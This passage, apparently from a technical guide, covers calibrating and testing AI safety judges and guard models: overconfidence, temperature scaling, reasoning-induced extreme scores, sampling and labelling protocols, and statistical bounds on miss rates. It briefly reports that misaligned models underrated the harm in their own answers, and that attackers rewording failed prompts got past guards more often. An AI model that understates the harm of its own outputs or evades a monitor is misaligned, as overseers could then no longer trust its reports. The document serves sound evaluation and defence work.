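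Hu showed this on general-purpose models, which resemble self-judges more closely than guard models do. All six were overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo 2 7B to 9.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, and a temperature of 9 turns a stated confidence of 99.9% into 68%. Temperature scaling cut the ECE to between about a third and a sixth of its original value but changed no verdicts.

The overall ECE was also a poor basis for choosing a model. OLMo had one of the lowest, 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama's was 36.8%, from an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones.

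Human review also depends on the ranking, because reviewing the least confident verdicts helps only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the verdicts for review, Qwen 2.5 32B's error rate fell from 13.6% on all verdicts to 4.4% on the remaining half. OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%, and changing the temperature could not have improved that result because it doesn't change the ranking.

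### Reasoning and stated confidence

Asking a judge to reason before scoring can damage its scores in a way that rescaling can't fix. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to detect unsafe text and compared its verdicts with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but at a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless text, the model missed 86% of unsafe text with reasoning and 60% without it. Reasoning had pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. One model gave a safe message a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end.

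Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found a more extreme case, a reasoning guard that put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. Moving the threshold between those values would change almost no verdicts, and a system selecting the top-scoring draft would have to choose among ties. Na's own guard, which scores without reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, and rescaling with a single temperature reduced that to 1.5%. Clamping training labels, as Anthropic's researchers did, limits the effect of extreme scores but doesn't restore the lost distinctions.

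Many commercial models don't expose their internal probabilities, so a developer has to ask for a confidence in words or numbers. In *Reasoning's Razor*, stated confidence did much worse than internal probabilities when false alarms had to be rare, and on several datasets it caught nothing. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *OBJEX(MT)*, had three models read jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, state the attacker's goal, and give their confidence. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B were right 44% of the time, with an average confidence of about 88%. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 52% of the time, and its average confidence was 81%. The accuracies are rough because GPT-4.1 marked the answers, using a cut-off based on only 100 human-labelled cases, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is too wide for that to explain it. Still, working out a hidden goal is harder than recognising harmful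 text.

More recent models have the same weakness on at least one unusual task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could infer an author's age from their writing. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, −0.02 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's typical confidence level was much more useful for identifying the model than for predicting whether its answer was right.

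### Confidence in one's own text

A guard model has different weights from the writer and special training for the task, so it is not a self-judge. The best calibration data on a model's own answers concern facts and mathematics. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions and placed each possible answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. They then asked in three ways how likely the answer was to be correct.

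Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked, and expected calibration error (ECE) was 10 to 26 points higher. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with an ECE 8 to 11 points higher. This is another form of self-attribution bias, and presenting the text as someone else's again reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Confidence in the four answers to a question should add up to 100%, since only one can be right, but the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

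A small amount of training data can improve a model's self-ratings. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) asked a Qwen model with only basic training to answer open-ended requests and predict how GPT-5.4 would score its answers, from 0 to 9, on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The predictions were better than chance but noisy and often overconfident. Training on 160 examples reduced the average error by 0.25 to 0.66 points. However, the model learned to predict GPT-5.4's scores, including any mistakes in them.

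No published study appears to measure, against human labels, how well calibrated a self-judge is on its own harmful drafts. In the nearest evidence, Weckauff and colleagues found that misaligned models scored their own harmful answers too low and their harmless ones too high. A developer who wants to rely on a self-judge's probabilities therefore has to measure their calibration.

### Testing the judge on fresh drafts

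The test should use new drafts by the deployed model, written in response to the kinds of prompt it will receive. Khullar and colleagues showed that a fixed set of text by other authors can make a self-judge look better than it is. The judge should see each draft exactly as it will in use, with the same instructions, context and settings, because small changes can affect its errors. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the models' main type of error reversed in 4 of 12 comparisons.

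People should then label the drafts without seeing the judge's verdicts. Labelling only the flagged drafts would not uncover any misses, but labelling every draft takes a lot of work when harm is rare. A compromise is to label all the flagged drafts and a random sample of the rest. In the running example, people would label the 170 flagged drafts and find 80 harmful ones. If they also labelled a random fifth of the 830 passed drafts and found 4 harmful ones, they would estimate 20 misses in all and a miss rate of 20%. This takes 336 labels instead of 1,000, but the estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 4 observed misses, which are compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 6% to 39%.

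A second labeller should check the drafts on which the judge and the first labeller disagree, and some of those on which they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would correct the labels in the judge's favour and miss mistakes that the judge and the first labeller share.

The developer can use one part of the labelled data to choose a threshold or temperature, and a separate part to measure the results. The results should include the miss rate for each kind of harm and the false-alarm rate for each kind of harmless draft. Refusals of harmful requests should have their own category, because an unsafe prompt can lead a judge to flag a safe response. When Lek and colleagues moved the same safe responses from safe prompts to unsafe ones, Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points.

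If the software will use the scores as probabilities, most of the labelling effort should go to drafts near or below the release threshold. If 152 independent drafts with scores under 2% turned out to include no harmful ones, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such drafts are harmful. The overconfident judge in the worked table would almost certainly fail this test, because 152 drafts sampled from its 600 confident passes would include about five harmful ones.

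Judging each draft at least twice shows whether the judge repeats its mistakes. If *m* is the miss rate and *b* is the share of harmful drafts that the judge misses both times, the correlation between the two verdicts is

*φ* = (*b* − *m*²)/(*m* − *m*²).

If a self-judge misses 20% of harmful drafts, two independent verdicts would both miss about 4 in 100. If the two verdicts actually both miss 16, their correlation is 0.75. By the formula Kohli used for panels of judges, five such verdicts are worth only 1.25 independent ones, so generating extra verdicts would waste compute.

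### How many harmful drafts does a test need?

If the true miss rate is *m*, a judge catches all of *n* independent harmful drafts with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a perfect result:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

A judge that misses none of 300 harmful drafts therefore has a miss rate of at most about 1%. With one miss in 300, the bound rises to 1.6%. In the running example, reducing the harmful share from 10% to 0.1% requires a miss rate of about 0.8%. To show that its miss rate is that low, the judge would have to catch every one of about 370 harmful drafts. If 10% of drafts are harmful, the developer must collect about 3,700 drafts to find 370 harmful ones, or several times more for a safer model.

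The bound applies only to the mixture of drafts tested. If the 300 drafts cover six kinds of harm equally, a perfect score shows only that the miss rate for each kind is below about 6%. A bound of 1% for every kind requires 300 harmful drafts of each kind.

The drafts must also be independent. Suppose the 300 drafts come from 30 prompts, ten from each, and misses on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. By the same formula, they are equivalent to about 55 independent drafts, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%. One draft from each of 300 prompts gives a much tighter bound on the overall miss rate, but it can't show whether the judge fails every time on a few prompts. Such repeated failures limit best-of-*N* selection, so the developer should also take repeated drafts from a smaller set of prompts.

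Even a large random sample of ordinary use is weak evidence of how the judge will perform against attackers, who search for the prompts on which it fails. When Bayoumi and colleagues let an attacker reword each failed prompt, attacks succeeded much more often than with a single fixed attempt. A developer who expects such attacks needs a separate test that allows repeated attempts at each request and counts the requests on which at least one attempt succeeds.
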